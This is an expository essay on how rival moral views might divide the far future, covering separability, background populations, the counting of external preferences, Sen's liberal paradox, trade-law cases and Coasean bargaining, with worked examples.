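Some people accept the implication. Parfit thinks it natural for telic egalitarians to include everyone who ever lives, so that it is bad if Inca peasants or Stone Age hunter-gatherers were worse off than we are. Those who find that hard to believe can adopt prioritarianism, which Parfit calls the *priority view*. He compares being badly off to being high on a mountain, where people would find it just as hard to breathe if no one else were lower down. Since the priority view looks only at each person's own level, it is separable, and how well off the Egyptians were doesn't affect how we should rank our options.

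### When the rest of the universe is large enough

Non-separable views can also become separable in practice. Tarsney and Thomas use the term *background population* for the people who will exist whatever we choose. They prove that as this population grows, many non-additive theories come to rank our options as some additive theory would.

For averagism the reason is simple. If *N* people in the background have average welfare *b*, adding *n* people with average welfare *a* changes the overall average by

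*n*(*a* − *b*)/(*N* + *n*).

When *N* is far larger than *n*, the denominator is almost the same for every option, so the ranking depends only on *n*(*a* − *b*). That is a critical-level view with *b* as its threshold. Each share now makes its own separate contribution, as here for the averagists and their 99 million neighbours:

| Background average | Averagists, 1 million at 10 | Neighbours, 99 million at 2 |
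|---|---|---|
| 0 | +10 million | +198 million |
| 2 | +8 million | 0 |
| 5 | +5 million | −297 million |

The averagists still care about other shares, but they can now put a fixed value on a conduct term without knowing what happens in a third share. Whether they want fewer neighbours depends on the background. Tarsney and Thomas suggest that if it consists mostly of small, short-lived animals, average welfare is probably close to zero and perhaps slightly negative. The averagists would then agree with T about nearly everything and would welcome the neighbours. If it consists mostly of advanced alien civilisations, the average could be very high, and the averagists would consider the same neighbours disastrous.

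Egalitarian views approach versions of the priority view. If α is 0.3 in the earlier formula, and half the background population is at welfare level 100 and half at 200, an extra point of welfare counts 1.6 for someone below 100, 1 for someone between 100 and 200, and 0.4 for someone above 200. Creating a person makes the world better only if their welfare is above about 47. Egalitarians would therefore ask neighbours to respect a minimum welfare level well above that of a life barely worth living, but they could say in advance how much each breach would matter.

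With rank-weighted views, the result depends on whether the weights fall to zero. If they level off above zero, the view approaches total utilitarianism, at least when nobody in the shares is worse off than the worst-off person in the background. Asheim and Zuber's weights fall to zero, and a large background turns their view into a form of leximin. A tiny benefit to someone worse off can then outweigh an astronomical benefit to someone slightly better off, so a neighbour can't make up for a low minimum welfare level by benefiting people who are better off.

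The view can also imply that adding an excellent life makes the world worse. This happens, for example, when the factor is 0.99, about 700 people are already at level 100, and the new person is at 99.9. Tarsney and Thomas call an extreme version of this the "snobbish conclusion" and write that it "seems crazy to us".

The background population has to be larger when more lives are at stake. Tarsney and Thomas estimate that at least 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals have lived since the dinosaurs died out, and at least 5 × 10²⁰ vertebrates in the past 500 million years. Either figure is far larger than the 10¹⁰ people now alive, but one estimate they cite allows for 10⁵² future lives if civilisation spreads through space. The animals of Earth's past are therefore a negligible background for an agreement that divides 20 billion galaxies.

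Only life beyond our reach could be numerous enough to stop each view's demands from depending on what the others do. The whole universe is at least 100 times larger than the part we could ever reach, so if civilisations are common, nearly all of them are part of a background population that our choices cannot affect. Tarsney and Thomas treat this possibility as speculative. If there are no such civilisations, the shares together contain nearly the whole population, and each view's demands again depend on what all the others do.

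Neighbours might also create a background on purpose. Tarsney and Thomas imagine total utilitarians in the Andromeda galaxy who want averagists in the Milky Way to maximise total welfare. The Andromedans create vast numbers of small animals with bland lives and send the averagists proof. In the earlier example, 10 billion animals at level 0 would lower the world average from 2.08 to about 0.02. Removing the 99 million neighbours would then reduce it to 0.001, so the averagists would stop asking for fewer neighbours. They would also be much further from the high average they wanted. A population limit that protects averagists therefore has to cover animals and any other beings whose welfare counts.

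### Unequal lives and unequal relationships

Some opponents of inequality have no complaint about distant strangers. Parfit contrasts telic egalitarians with *deontic egalitarians*, who object to inequality only when it involves some wrong, such as an unfair distribution. Deontic egalitarians find no injustice in the divided world, because neither half caused the difference or knew about it. *Relational egalitarians* object to inequality between people who have some morally important relationship, such as trading with each other or belonging to the same political community. Tarsney and colleagues point out that this view isn't separable either, but that the Egypt objection has no force against it, since it is reasonable to consider how a child would fare compared with the people it will live among.

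A negotiator can use Parfit's cases to tell these groups apart. In one case, half the people are at a level of 100, half are at 200, and the two halves never meet. People who think this inequality makes nothing worse probably object to injustice or unequal relationships. Those who would prefer everyone at 140 may be telic egalitarians or hold the priority view. To tell which, the negotiator can ask whether it would be better in any way if the better-off half fell to 100 and nobody gained. Telic egalitarians would say yes, and holders of the priority view would say no.

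A plain division could satisfy relational egalitarians if they cared only about their own relationships and the shares interacted little. But many would also object to masters and servants inside T's share, even if they had little contact with either. This objection is an additive outside concern much like K's, and it might remain even if the servants' welfare rose, as long as they were still subordinate.

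Deontic egalitarians may object to the settlement itself. Parfit considers a view on which, if resources fall on people like manna, we have no duty to correct an unequal natural distribution but must distribute equally if we distribute at all. Unreached galaxies are a lot like manna, and a settlement deliberately distributes them. People with this view would ask for equal portions per person when the settlement is signed. If T received 60% of the resources because it had 60% of the people, they might have no further demands, even if one share later became much richer than another.

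## Deciding which outside objections should count

So far, each party's score has included all its outside concerns at whatever weight the party gives them. If a fair settlement has to make up for the 0.30 that K loses through T's practice, K could enlarge its claim just by disapproving of more of what T does. A bigot who hates seeing a minority prosper would also have a claim. Several philosophers and economists have therefore proposed ignoring preferences about what other people have or do, called external preferences, when adding up people's claims.

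### Why Sarah's admirers might not count

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin introduced the distinction between external and personal preferences in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977). According to BLTC Research's *Preference*, he argued that external preferences should be left out to avoid "double counting". He was addressing a form of utilitarianism that tries to satisfy as many preferences as possible, weighted only by their strength. He thought its appeal was that it treats people as equals.

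Dworkin's *Is There a Right to Pornography?* (1981) imagines a community where many people love a woman called Sarah and want her preferences to count double. Suppose Sarah would gain 10 from owning a garden and Ben would gain 12. Ben should get it, but if five admirers would each gain 1 from Sarah having it, her side's total rises to 15 and she gets it instead. A law that gave Sarah's preferences extra weight, which nobody would call neutral, would have had the same result.

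Hatred can distort the total in the same way. If enough Nazis want Jews to have less, a calculation that includes this wish will give Jews less. To prevent this, Dworkin proposes a right to moral independence, under which nobody loses liberty or resources because others think their way of life ignoble.

This right would still let K make some demands of T. Dworkin allows limits on displaying pornography in public, because people may not want to come across it on the way to the grocer. K could likewise refuse to receive broadcasts about T's servants. Dworkin also allows restrictions that prevent crime, so K could object to the servants if it feared that T would turn them into an army. But K could not demand that T give up its servants merely because K finds servitude degrading.

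The utilitarian economist John Harsanyi proposed a narrower exclusion in *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour*. He wanted to count the preferences people would have if they knew all the facts and reasoned carefully, except for any that still came from sadism, envy, resentment or malice. He argued that utilitarians help others out of goodwill, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige anyone to help that person hurt someone else. The sadist still belongs to the moral community, but "not with his whole personality". A footnote in Harsanyi's *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* (1992) goes much further, excluding all external preferences from the social total.

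The political theorist Robert Goodin, in *Utilitarianism as a Public Philosophy* (1995), calls this kind of exclusion "laundering" preferences. Goodin separates *output filters*, which rule out certain decisions however many people want them, from *input filters*, which ignore certain preferences before anyone adds them up. Constitutional rights are mostly output filters. Goodin thinks they are not enough, because a government that weighs a humiliating preference insults the people it targets, even if a right then blocks the result.

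Goodin tries to justify laundering by appealing to people's own preferences. He argues that people may agree to give up their meddlesome preferences if everyone else does the same. He also argues that sadists enjoy humiliating a person more than kicking a dog only because society recognises that people have dignity, so sadists implicitly prefer policies that respect dignity. But a sadist could consistently want society to respect everyone's dignity except one victim's.

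### Hart's objections

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied to Dworkin in 1979 that counting external preferences doesn't count anybody twice. Sarah's admirers have preferences of their own, he argued, and ignoring those preferences fails to treat the admirers as equals. Dworkin answered that Hart would be right if preferences were votes, since people who cast their only vote for Sarah have none left for themselves. But an admirer who reports a wish for Sarah's success, Dworkin said, gives up no influence over anything else.

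However, Dworkin doesn't insist on the phrase "double counting" and bases his argument on consistency. Neutral utilitarians believe that everyone's preferences deserve equal weight, which implies that the Nazi theory of justice must be false. Officials who accept neutral utilitarianism cannot consistently oppose the Nazi theory and also work to satisfy the people who believe it.

Hart also denied that outvoting a minority insults it, since the vote may mean only that its members are too few. Dworkin agrees when the majority is protecting its own safety, but not when the case for a ban depends on the majority's disgust at how the minority lives.

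Hart gives the example of the 1967 reform that legalised homosexual relationships in England. If the disinterested support of heterosexual liberals decided the outcome, Dworkin seems to be objecting to the preferences that ended an injustice. Dworkin replies that the liberals' argument for reform was that the law was unjust, not that their opinion was popular. This argument would have been just as good if hardly anyone had accepted it.

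The constitutional scholar John Hart Ely discussed the distinction between external and personal preferences in the Duke Law Journal (1983). The distinction is hard to apply because many people have mixed motives. Somebody who wants pornography out of shop windows may want both to protect their own experience of sex and to condemn the customers. Dworkin would allow a restriction in such cases if it does no serious damage to the people it restricts, even by their own judgment. Chang's *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (2000) has a separate heading for personal preferences based on external ones. K's members might fit this description if they said they could not enjoy their own galaxies while T kept servants.

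Dworkin's reply about the 1967 reform matters for dividing the future because K's members would also say that they are making an argument, and that how strongly they feel is irrelevant. But T rejects the argument, and the purpose of dividing the future was to avoid settling who is right.

### One book and two readers

Ignoring external preferences can also leave everybody with an outcome they like less. The economist Amartya Sen showed in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970) that giving people a private sphere can conflict with respecting even unanimous preferences.

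Sen's example has one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and two possible readers, Prude and Lewd. At most one of them will read it. They rank the three outcomes as follows:

| | Prude | Lewd |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it |
| Middle | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Worst | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Prude would rather read the book than leave it to Lewd, whom it might corrupt. Lewd would enjoy reading the book, but would get even more enjoyment from Prude having to read it.

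Now suppose that people may decide for themselves whether to read a book.

1. If the choice is between Prude reading it and nobody reading it, Prude should decide. Prude prefers that nobody read it, so that outcome is better than Prude reading it.
2. If the choice is between Lewd reading it and nobody reading it, Lewd should decide. Lewd wants to read it, so that outcome is better than nobody reading it.
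3. Both prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it. According to the *Pareto principle*, an outcome that everyone prefers is better, so Prude reading it is better than Lewd reading it.

The three steps form a circle. Whichever outcome we choose, one of these steps ranks another above it.

Sen proved that the problem extends beyond this example. No method of social choice can accept every possible set of individual rankings, follow unanimous preferences and let at least two people each settle one choice between two outcomes. Lecture slides that share Sen's title, *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (2009), present a version with weaker rights, which protect each person's preference in only one direction. In the example, the conflict arises even if Prude has only the right to refuse the book and Lewd has only the right to read it.

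The same circle can arise between shares. Suppose engineers have designed one community of willing servants, which either T or K could host. K would most like nobody to create it, but would rather host it under gentle rules than let T host it. T would most like K to host it, hoping K would come to approve, but would rather host it itself than have nobody create it. If each party decides what happens in its own share, K declines and T hosts the community, although both would prefer K to host it.

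T might describe the servants as fulfilled workers, while K might describe them as slaves. Mapping Ignorance reports a proof by the philosopher Hun Chung that rights can still conflict with the Pareto principle even when the theory allows for such differences in how people understand an event.

### Three responses to the paradox

In 1974 the philosopher Allan Gibbard proposed that people can waive their rights. If Prude refuses the book, Lewd will use the right to read it, the outcome Prude likes least. Prude therefore does better by waiving the right to refuse. Lewd has no reason to waive the right to read, because using it doesn't lead to anything worse for Lewd. Step 1 no longer applies, and Prude reads the book.

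In 1975 the mathematician Julian Blau proposed discounting meddlesome preferences instead. People are meddlesome if they care more about overriding someone else's private choice than about making their own. Prude ranks nobody reading the book as best, Lewd reading it as worst, and Prude reading it in between. Prude therefore cares more about whether Lewd reads it than about whether Prude does. Lewd is meddlesome in the same way. If their agreement in step 3 rests on meddling, we can disregard it, and Lewd reads the book.

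The two readers could also make a contract that Prude alone will read the book. *Lewd and Prude* (Crooked Timber, 2009) quotes a passage in which they agree to this, given how strongly each feels. Gibbard's rule about when rights lapse gives the same result, but here the readers reach it by bargaining.

| Response | What gives way | Who reads the book |
|---|---|---|
| Gibbard's waivable rights | Prude's right to refuse | Prude |
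| Blau's discounting | The unanimous preference | Lewd |
| A contract | Each reader's freedom, by consent | Prude |

A settlement among moral views is itself a contract, so contracting is the natural response here, but the contract would be hard to enforce. Once Lewd has promised not to read the book, Prude would like to stop reading it, and the only way Lewd could make sure Prude kept reading would be to intrude on the private sphere that the rights were meant to protect.

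Blau's test also gives strange results when applied to moral views. K gains 1.00 from its own share and loses 0.30 through T's, so it cares more about its own affairs and isn't meddlesome. S gains nothing from activity in its own share and loses 0.60 through T's, so it is meddlesome. The test would therefore count K's mild objection to its neighbours' conduct but exclude S's objection, even though S cares almost entirely about other people's suffering.

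Another option is to trust that the parties won't have meddlesome preferences. *Republicans* in political philosophy, such as Philip Pettit, would find this unsatisfactory, since they think people are unfree if others have the power to interfere with them, even if those others never use it. Christian List's *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* (2004) shows that this idea of freedom is formally very close to Sen's and faces a version of the same paradox. List argues that republicans cannot easily escape the paradox by restricting which preferences people may have.

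### What a full filter does to a moral view

Dworkin's examples concern people with their own lives, so Sarah's admirers still have plenty of personal preferences after we ignore their feelings about Sarah. But a filter that removes every preference a party has about what happens outside its own share leaves some moral views with no preferences at all.

| | T | S | K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original shares, all concerns counted | 0.62 | −0.60 | 0.70 |
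| Original shares, outside concerns ignored | 0.60 | 0 | 1.00 |
| T takes S's share, outside concerns ignored | 0.80 | 0 | 1.00 |
| T takes S's share, all concerns counted | 0.82 | −0.80 | 0.60 |

Giving S's whole share to T would lower S's unfiltered score from −0.60 to −0.80, and K would lose too. With the filter, S scores 0 whatever happens, and a negotiator looking only at filtered scores would conclude that the transfer helps T and harms nobody.

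The table also treats T more leniently than Dworkin's definition would, because that definition counts a preference as external if it is about other people, not other territories. T wants its galaxies to contain vast numbers of happy people, almost none of whom will be T's present supporters. A strict reading of the definition would therefore exclude T's view along with S's. It would leave only the claims of people who want galaxies for their own use, such as those who want to fill them with simulations of themselves.

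Drawing the line around shares instead of persons saves T, but it needs a justification. We can't say that T's galaxies are T's own business because T owns them, since the settlement is supposed to decide who owns what and on what conditions. Goodin finds the same circularity in John Stuart Mill's defence of liberty. If private actions are those that affect no one else, no actions are private, and if they are those that violate no one's rights, we can't use their privacy to explain why people have those rights.

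Non-separable views pose a different problem because they contain no separate concern about other groups' shares that a negotiator could remove. For example, counting only average welfare within the averagists' own share would replace their view with one they reject.

Dworkin's argument from consistency is also weaker here than in an ordinary state. It applies to a government that has adopted neutral utilitarianism as its complete theory of justice. Dworkin accepts that a thinner theory could consistently give the Nazi and the utilitarian equal weight when they choose a constitution. A settlement among moral views resembles that thinner theory, because the parties haven't agreed on what justice requires. They may have excellent reasons for refusing to weigh a Nazi's wishes, but they can't appeal to consistency with a theory they don't share.

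Reciprocal forbearance looks more promising because it doesn't require a shared theory. It would work if T, S and K each objected to something the others did, but nobody objects to what happens in S's empty share or in K's. If all three agreed to drop their outside concerns, S would give up its objection to a loss of 0.60, and K would give up its objection to a loss of 0.30. T would give up a bonus of 0.02 and would be the only party freed from complaints. Goodin recognises a similar limit in politics, where majorities are quite sure they will never need the forbearance of some permanent minorities.

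Goodin thinks people often filter their own preferences when they decide things together, but in the opposite direction from Dworkin's filter. A single vote almost never decides an election, so voters gain little by voting selfishly and can use the vote to take a moral stand. Goodin cites research suggesting that voters reward governments more for improvements in the national economy than for improvements in their own finances. If this is right, people ratifying a settlement may set aside their private wishes and vote on the external concerns that a full filter would remove.

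### Filters that keep some objections

A narrower filter would count only objections made on behalf of a victim. All of S's objections would count, since they concern beings who suffer. The filter would exclude objections from the person who wants galaxies left untouched and from people who dislike the idea of a galaxy full of machines that feel nothing.

The parties would still need to agree on who can be a victim. Opponents of abortion would include embryos, and some religious parties would include people whose neighbours lead them away from God. Limiting the list to beings that can feel would exclude many of these claims, along with claims on behalf of ecosystems and species. Environmentalists would have good reason to complain that the parties had ruled against them in advance by choosing this filter.

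The willing servants can feel, but T would point out that they enjoy their lives and would not have existed otherwise. K could reply that their designers wronged them by choosing their desires. An averagist who wants T to create fewer people would find it harder to identify a victim if all those people have lives worth living.

Another option is to keep every objection except those based on disgust or rivalry, which is close to Harsanyi's original list. Environmentalists could then object to the development of untouched galaxies, and K could object to servitude, but a party that just wanted its neighbours to have less impressive cities would be excluded. This option would also distinguish S from a sadist, which a full filter does not. Harsanyi excluded malice on the grounds that moral obligations come from sympathy, and S's concern for strangers in distant galaxies is a very pure case of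 sympathy.

Disgust and conviction are harder to separate. Someone who is disgusted by obedient minds may be responding to a real wrong that they can't yet explain. Others will say that their opponents' principles are disguised disgust. Rivalry can also resemble a moral view, and a filter meant to exclude envy might exclude telic egalitarians by mistake, since they see some good in levelling down. Parties would also have an incentive to misreport their motives, which a later section discusses.

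Dworkin's rule for mixed motives could help when nobody can tell what motivates an objection. It would allow restrictions that do no serious damage by the restricted party's own standards. The reform that makes T lose 2% of its value might qualify. A ban on servants probably wouldn't if T's followers had built their whole way of life around having them.

We could avoid judging the objectors' motives by counting the victims' own interests directly. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng, in a reply to Harsanyi, argues that social evaluation should ignore people's concern for others' welfare where it makes their preferences diverge from their own welfare. An objector's distress would still count, because it affects the objector's welfare, but the objector's wish to help the victims would not count in addition to the benefit the victims receive.

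Suppose a practice gives 20 people 10 units of benefit each and does 3 units of harm to each victim. A direct count includes only these benefits and harms. With 100 victims, the practice does 300 units of harm and 200 of good, so a direct count would prohibit it even if no outsiders knew about it. With ten victims, it does only 30 units of harm, so a direct count would clearly allow it. But if 500 outsiders each had a preference of strength 1 against the practice, counting those preferences would clearly favor a ban. A direct count keeps the verdict from depending on how many outsiders have heard about the victims.

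But S and T disagree about how to do the counting. In the earlier example, T's reform cut happiness per unit of resources from 100 to 93.6 and suffering from 5 to 0.5. If the two have equal weight, the total falls slightly, from 95 to 93.1, but if suffering has ten times the weight, it rises from 50 to 88.6. For S, no amount of happiness makes up for the suffering. Choosing a weight would therefore settle the dispute that led the parties to divide the future.

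If the servants were as happy as they seemed, a direct count would also give no weight to K's complaint, and might even favor creating more servants. So the method works best for extreme, unwanted suffering, which T and S both consider bad, and worst for practices whose alleged victims are content.

A party whose objection fails a filter can't claim a change as a right, but it can still trade for it. If S has a right to the reform, T has to carry it out without compensation; otherwise, S can still get the reform by giving T land, as in their earlier deal. The suffering per unit falls by 90% either way, so the choice of filter mainly determines which party bears the burden. The choice matters much more for a party that has nothing to offer, or for victims whose only advocate is poor.

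### Seal products and pork

Courts have faced a similar question when a community passes laws because it morally objects to what happens elsewhere. In two prominent cases, courts let such communities restrict what people could sell in the communities' own markets.

The European Union banned most trade in seal products in 2009, largely because many Europeans considered commercial seal hunts cruel. It made exceptions for hunts by Inuit and other indigenous communities and for small hunts done to manage marine resources. Canada and Norway challenged the ban at the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose rules allow members to restrict trade when necessary to protect public morals.

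In May 2014 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that the EU's ban on seal products was necessary to protect public morals. Canada had argued that Europeans tolerated comparable suffering in their own slaughterhouses and wildlife hunts. The Appellate Body replied that a WTO member need not respond to similar moral concerns in the same way. It also upheld a finding that certifying individual hunts as humane was not a realistic alternative.

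The European Union still lost on how it applied the ban. The indigenous exception had helped Inuit hunters in Greenland much more than those in Canada. The Union also couldn't explain how its treatment of indigenous hunts, which can also cause seals pain, fitted its concern for the animals' welfare. In 2015 it kept the general ban but tightened the indigenous exception to require due regard for animal welfare and abolished the exception for managing marine resources.

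The Appellate Body therefore examined the law's consistency much more closely than the merits of the moral objection. It also left open whether the public morals exception has a territorial limit, because the parties hadn't argued the point.

The American case concerned Proposition 12, which California's voters approved in 2018. It bans the sale of pork from the offspring of sows kept in spaces too small to turn around in, wherever the farm is. California imports almost all its pork, so most of the cost of changing farms falls on other states. Pork producers argued that the law violated the US Constitution's limits on state interference with interstate commerce.

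The Supreme Court rejected their challenge in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* in May 2023. All nine justices refused to adopt a rule that would almost automatically invalidate state laws that had the practical effect of controlling commerce elsewhere. California treated its own producers the same as everyone else's, so the challengers couldn't complain of protectionism.

The justices disagreed about whether courts should weigh a law's burdens on other states against its local benefits. Justice Neil Gorsuch, joined on this point by two others, wrote that judges have no way to compare economic costs with moral benefits. Four justices in the majority thought the producers hadn't shown a substantial enough burden. The four justices outside the majority would have sent the case back for further consideration. One of them, Brett Kavanaugh, warned that states might exclude goods because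 of their makers' policies on immigration, wages or abortion.

After the ruling, members of Congress introduced bills, including the Save Our Bacon Act of 2025, to stop states from imposing such standards on farms elsewhere. In June 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear another challenge to Proposition 12, this one from Iowa pork producers.

Both laws have force outside their own borders only because foreign hunters and out-of-state farmers want to sell to the people who object. K could use the same method if T wanted to sell K something made by servants. If the two shares never trade, K will need a term governing T's conduct in the settlement itself.

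## Bargaining over conduct in other shares

K will usually have to offer something in return for a term in the settlement that governs T's conduct. The philosopher Toby Ord calls such exchanges *moral trade*. In an example from Forethought, Annie wants people to recycle and Bob hates litter. Bob starts recycling in return for Annie's promise to stop dropping litter, and both think the world is better for it. In a divided future, people who value only bliss and people who value only wisdom could agree to fill both their shares with people who are blissful and wise.

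Without a deal, opposed moral views can waste all their resources working against each other. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, imagine a donor torn equally between total utilitarianism and anti-natalism, which opposes creating new people. If half the money funds a fertility programme and the other half funds contraception, the two cancel out. Both views would prefer to spend all of it on malaria nets, but neither gains by switching its own half alone, so they need an agreement to fund the nets.

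### What happens if nobody agrees

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, use the standard term *disagreement point* for what the parties get if talks fail. No party will accept a deal that gives it less than this, and a party with little to gain from a deal can hold out for better terms.

Whoever designs a settlement has to choose this starting rule. One option is to leave each view free in its own share, so that objectors have to compensate the owner for any change. Another is to give objectors a veto, so that the owner has to offer them something in return for permission. The parties could also agree on minimum standards for everyone and bargain only over what goes beyond them. For the running example, suppose the minimum standard is the reform from the earlier deal with S, which cuts T's suffering by 90% and T's value by 2%.

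| Starting rule, before any trade | T | S | K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each view is free in its own share | 0.62 | −0.60 | 0.70 |
| Objectors hold vetoes | 0.02 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Minimum standard on suffering | 0.608 | −0.06 | 0.70 |

The veto would let S keep T's 60% empty. Any civilisation T could build would contain some suffering, so T would need S's permission to build anything, and S would refuse every offer because it already has its best possible outcome. T would be unlikely to sign a settlement on those terms. The minimum standard would give S most of what it wants with little loss to T, but the parties would first have to agree on the standard, which would reopen the dispute over which objections count.

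Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also consider a lottery for total control as the disagreement point. If each party's chance of winning matched its share, T and S would expect the same scores as under a plain division, because their scores are proportional to territory. K's expected score would fall from 0.70 to −0.10, because it would trade a share four times as large as it needs for a 20% chance of owning everything and a 60% chance that T would own everything. With that lottery as the alternative, K would have to accept almost any deal.

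### The Coase theorem

The economist Ronald Coase published the best-known argument about starting rules in 1960. Suppose a factory's smoke costs a laundry $100 a day, and a filter would cost the factory $60 a day. If the laundry has a right to clean air, the factory fits the filter. If the factory has a right to pollute, the laundry pays it between $60 and $100 a day to fit the filter. If the filter cost $150 a day instead, nobody would fit it under either rule. The starting rule therefore determines who pays, but not whether the air is clean.

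Economists at the University of Chicago at first thought this was wrong. The editor Aaron Director objected that producers who weren't liable for harm would cause too much of it. But a factory that refuses the laundry's offer gives up the money it would have been paid to stop smoking, so the smoke costs the factory money even when it owes the laundry nothing.

Economists have published dozens of versions of the resulting *Coase theorem*, many of them inconsistent with one another. *The Coase Theorem at Sixty* (Medema 2020) gives a valid one. If people are rational and bargaining costs nothing, they will reach an efficient outcome whoever starts with the rights. The outcome will also be the same whoever starts with the rights if two more conditions hold. One is, roughly, that an extra unit of wealth is worth the same to people however much they already have. The other is that limited wealth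 doesn't stop anyone from expressing how much something matters to them.

Efficiency guarantees little here. An outcome is efficient if nobody can gain without somebody else losing, so a future in which T never builds anything can be efficient, because any civilisation T built would make S worse off. The further conditions also fail. K places no value on spare land, and S has only 20 points to spend however much it hates suffering. So for T, S and K, the starting rule can decide what happens in T's galaxies as well as who compensates whom for it.

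Coase also argued that harm is reciprocal. Smoke harms the laundry, but stopping the smoke harms the factory, so the sensible aim is to avoid the more serious harm. Medema suggests that this may be the most controversial part of Coase's article. The argument is especially awkward between moral views, since T and S have no common unit and disagree about which harm is more serious. K would add that a slaveholder's loss from abolition shouldn't count in the same way as the wrong of slavery.

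The Coase theorem assumes that bargaining is costless, which may be less of a problem in the far future than today. One critic placed the theorem in a "transactions costs-free fairyland", and Coase devoted most of his article to a world where bargaining is expensive. Forethought expects superintelligent negotiators to find deals cheaply and to make contracts that nobody can break.

### Side payments and poor objectors

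In *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, Lloyd applies these ideas to a single person who is unsure which moral theory is true. On Lloyd's account, someone with 60% confidence in a theory that favours global health and 40% in one that favours future generations should treat the theories as property owners, with 60% of the person's charitable budget belonging to the first and 40% to the second. The owners can then trade and sign contracts, and the person should do whatever they agree on.

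In Lloyd's proposal, the theories that own resources care how the others use theirs, so their contracts can include terms about conduct. In one example, two theories each control 50 units of money. The first values each unit spent on X at 10, on Y at 9 and on Z at −10. The second also values Y at 9, but values X at −10 and Z at 10. If each theory spends all its money on its favourite, each scores 0. If both buy only Y, each scores 900. The contract has to be binding, because a theory that switched back to its favourite while the other kept buying Y would score 950.

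Owners can also insure against each other's future conduct. In another of Lloyd's examples, there is a 20% chance that more money will arrive later, to be split equally between two owners with different moral theories. The first strongly objects to how the second would spend its half. The first lets the second decide how to spend all of today's money, and in return the second promises to spend about half of its later portion harmlessly if the money comes. The deal raises the first owner's expected score from 0 to about 36 and the second's from 100 to about 115. Such conditional contracts might also be useful for dividing galaxies that nobody has reached.

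Michael St. Jules asked Lloyd online whether a theory should have to compensate others for doing what they consider harmful. Lloyd answered that the approach already accounts for such harm through the Coase theorem. If B can pay A to avoid a harmful choice, A loses that payment by making the choice, so A has to count the harm as a cost.

St. Jules accepted that this works but thought it could be unfair to B, because polluters don't pay for their pollution and collect money for polluting less. B may also have too little to trade, even if A has a second choice that is nearly as good for A and harmless to B. In the running example, T wants a little over 1.2 points of territory in exchange for cutting its suffering by 90%. If S had only one point, it could get the reform in about four-fifths of T's territory, and with a tenth of a point it could get it in about 8%. If T offered the reform only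 as a whole, S could not get it in either case.

Requiring those who cause harm to compensate others has problems too. St. Jules noted that under this rule, holders of a fringe view who found everyone else's plans appalling could collect far too many resources. Perhaps indifference should be the default, so that nobody can burden others with their own concerns. But a fringe view's most important goals might all be harmful by nearly everyone else's standards, so that no offer would persuade its holders to give them up. If causing harm takes far fewer resources than doing good, the majority could then use a great deal of its resources to limit the damage. St. Jules thought a supermajority should perhaps be able to forbid the harm in that case, which comes close to setting minimum standards first.

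Lloyd's theory has an easier task than a settlement between groups, because theories in one person's head can't break their contracts, and the person's confidence in each theory determines its share. Lloyd also argues that when new evidence arrives, the person should follow the contracts the theories would have signed if they had known it all along. So in the insurance example, once the later money arrives, the worried theory gets much less protection than it bargained for. That rule may be reasonable for one person trying to act well, but it would be useless to K, which would buy insurance so that T couldn't reopen the terms once the danger was real.

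### Completing the deal with K

The earlier deal, in which S gives T 15 points and T cuts its suffering by 90%, leaves K worse off. But K has 15 points that it doesn't need. Suppose K gives them to T in return for T ending the practice, and T loses 10% of its value by doing so.

T now has 90 points, each worth 0.98 × 0.90 = 0.882 of its value before the two reforms, so they give T 0.794. K's remaining 5 points add 0.005, for a total of about 0.80.

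| Settlement | T | S | K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain division | 0.62 | −0.60 | 0.70 |
| S gives T 15 points for less suffering | 0.755 | −0.075 | 0.625 |
| K also gives T 15 points to end the practice | 0.799 | −0.09 | 1.00 |

All three parties do much better than under the plain division. K gets everything it could want. The version of K that loses everything from a single instance would too, and its score would rise from 0 to 1.00.

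T can already get 0.755 from its deal with S, so it will refuse K's offer unless ending the practice would lose it less than about 15% of its value. K would have done slightly better to approach T first, because fifteen points are a quarter of T's original territory but only a fifth of what it holds after dealing with S. Without the deal with S, T would have accepted a loss of up to 18%. The two reforms may also conflict. If T had planned to reduce suffering by redesigning its workers to enjoy serving, K's term would rule that out, and T would have to find a less efficient method.

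The number of points S gives T for the reduction in suffering is also negotiable, and could be anywhere from 1.2 to 20. Under the Nash bargaining solution, which Tomasik applied to the ecologists and welfarists, S would hand over all 20, because it loses so little with each point compared with what it gains from the reform. Lloyd tentatively prefers a rule under which each party ranks the acceptable deals and the least satisfied party ends up as high in its own ranking as possible. Under that rule, S would give the midpoint, about 10.6 points. When one side cares far more about conduct than about territory, the choice of rule can matter almost as much as the starting point.

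K has even less reason to bargain. T would accept as few as 9.4 points, but K has no use for the rest, so T can ask for all 15. S is better off if K keeps them, because they contain no suffering while K holds them. The deal with K lowers S's score from −0.075 to −0.09, which S could fairly resent. T could make up for this by cutting suffering by about 92% instead of 90%.

If T doesn't, S may try to leave K out. S still has 5 points, and could offer them to T on condition that T doesn't deal with K. T would then score 0.804 and S −0.08, both slightly better than in the three-way deal, while K would fall to 0.60. K could outbid S by adding about 0.7 of a point from the land it needs. T would benefit whoever won, and K would still score 0.86 even if giving up that land reduced what it achieves at home by 14%.

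### Agreements that a smaller group can always break

In some bargains, no counteroffer can keep everyone in the agreement. The classic example is the *garbage game* from Shapley and Shubik's *On the Core of an Economic System with Externalities* (1969). Each player has one bag of garbage and must dump it in somebody's yard. Players can form groups and compensate one another. If a group breaks away, its members dump their bags on the outsiders, and the outsiders dump theirs on the group. If everyone joins one group, there are no outsiders, so the players have to keep all the bags.

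An agreement is safe if no group could do better by leaving it. Three players have 3 bags to bear between them. Any two who left would receive only the third player's bag, so a safe agreement can't make any pair bear more than 1 bag. There are three pairs, so their burdens can add up to at most 3. But each player belongs to two pairs, so this sum counts every bag twice and must be 6, which means no agreement is safe.

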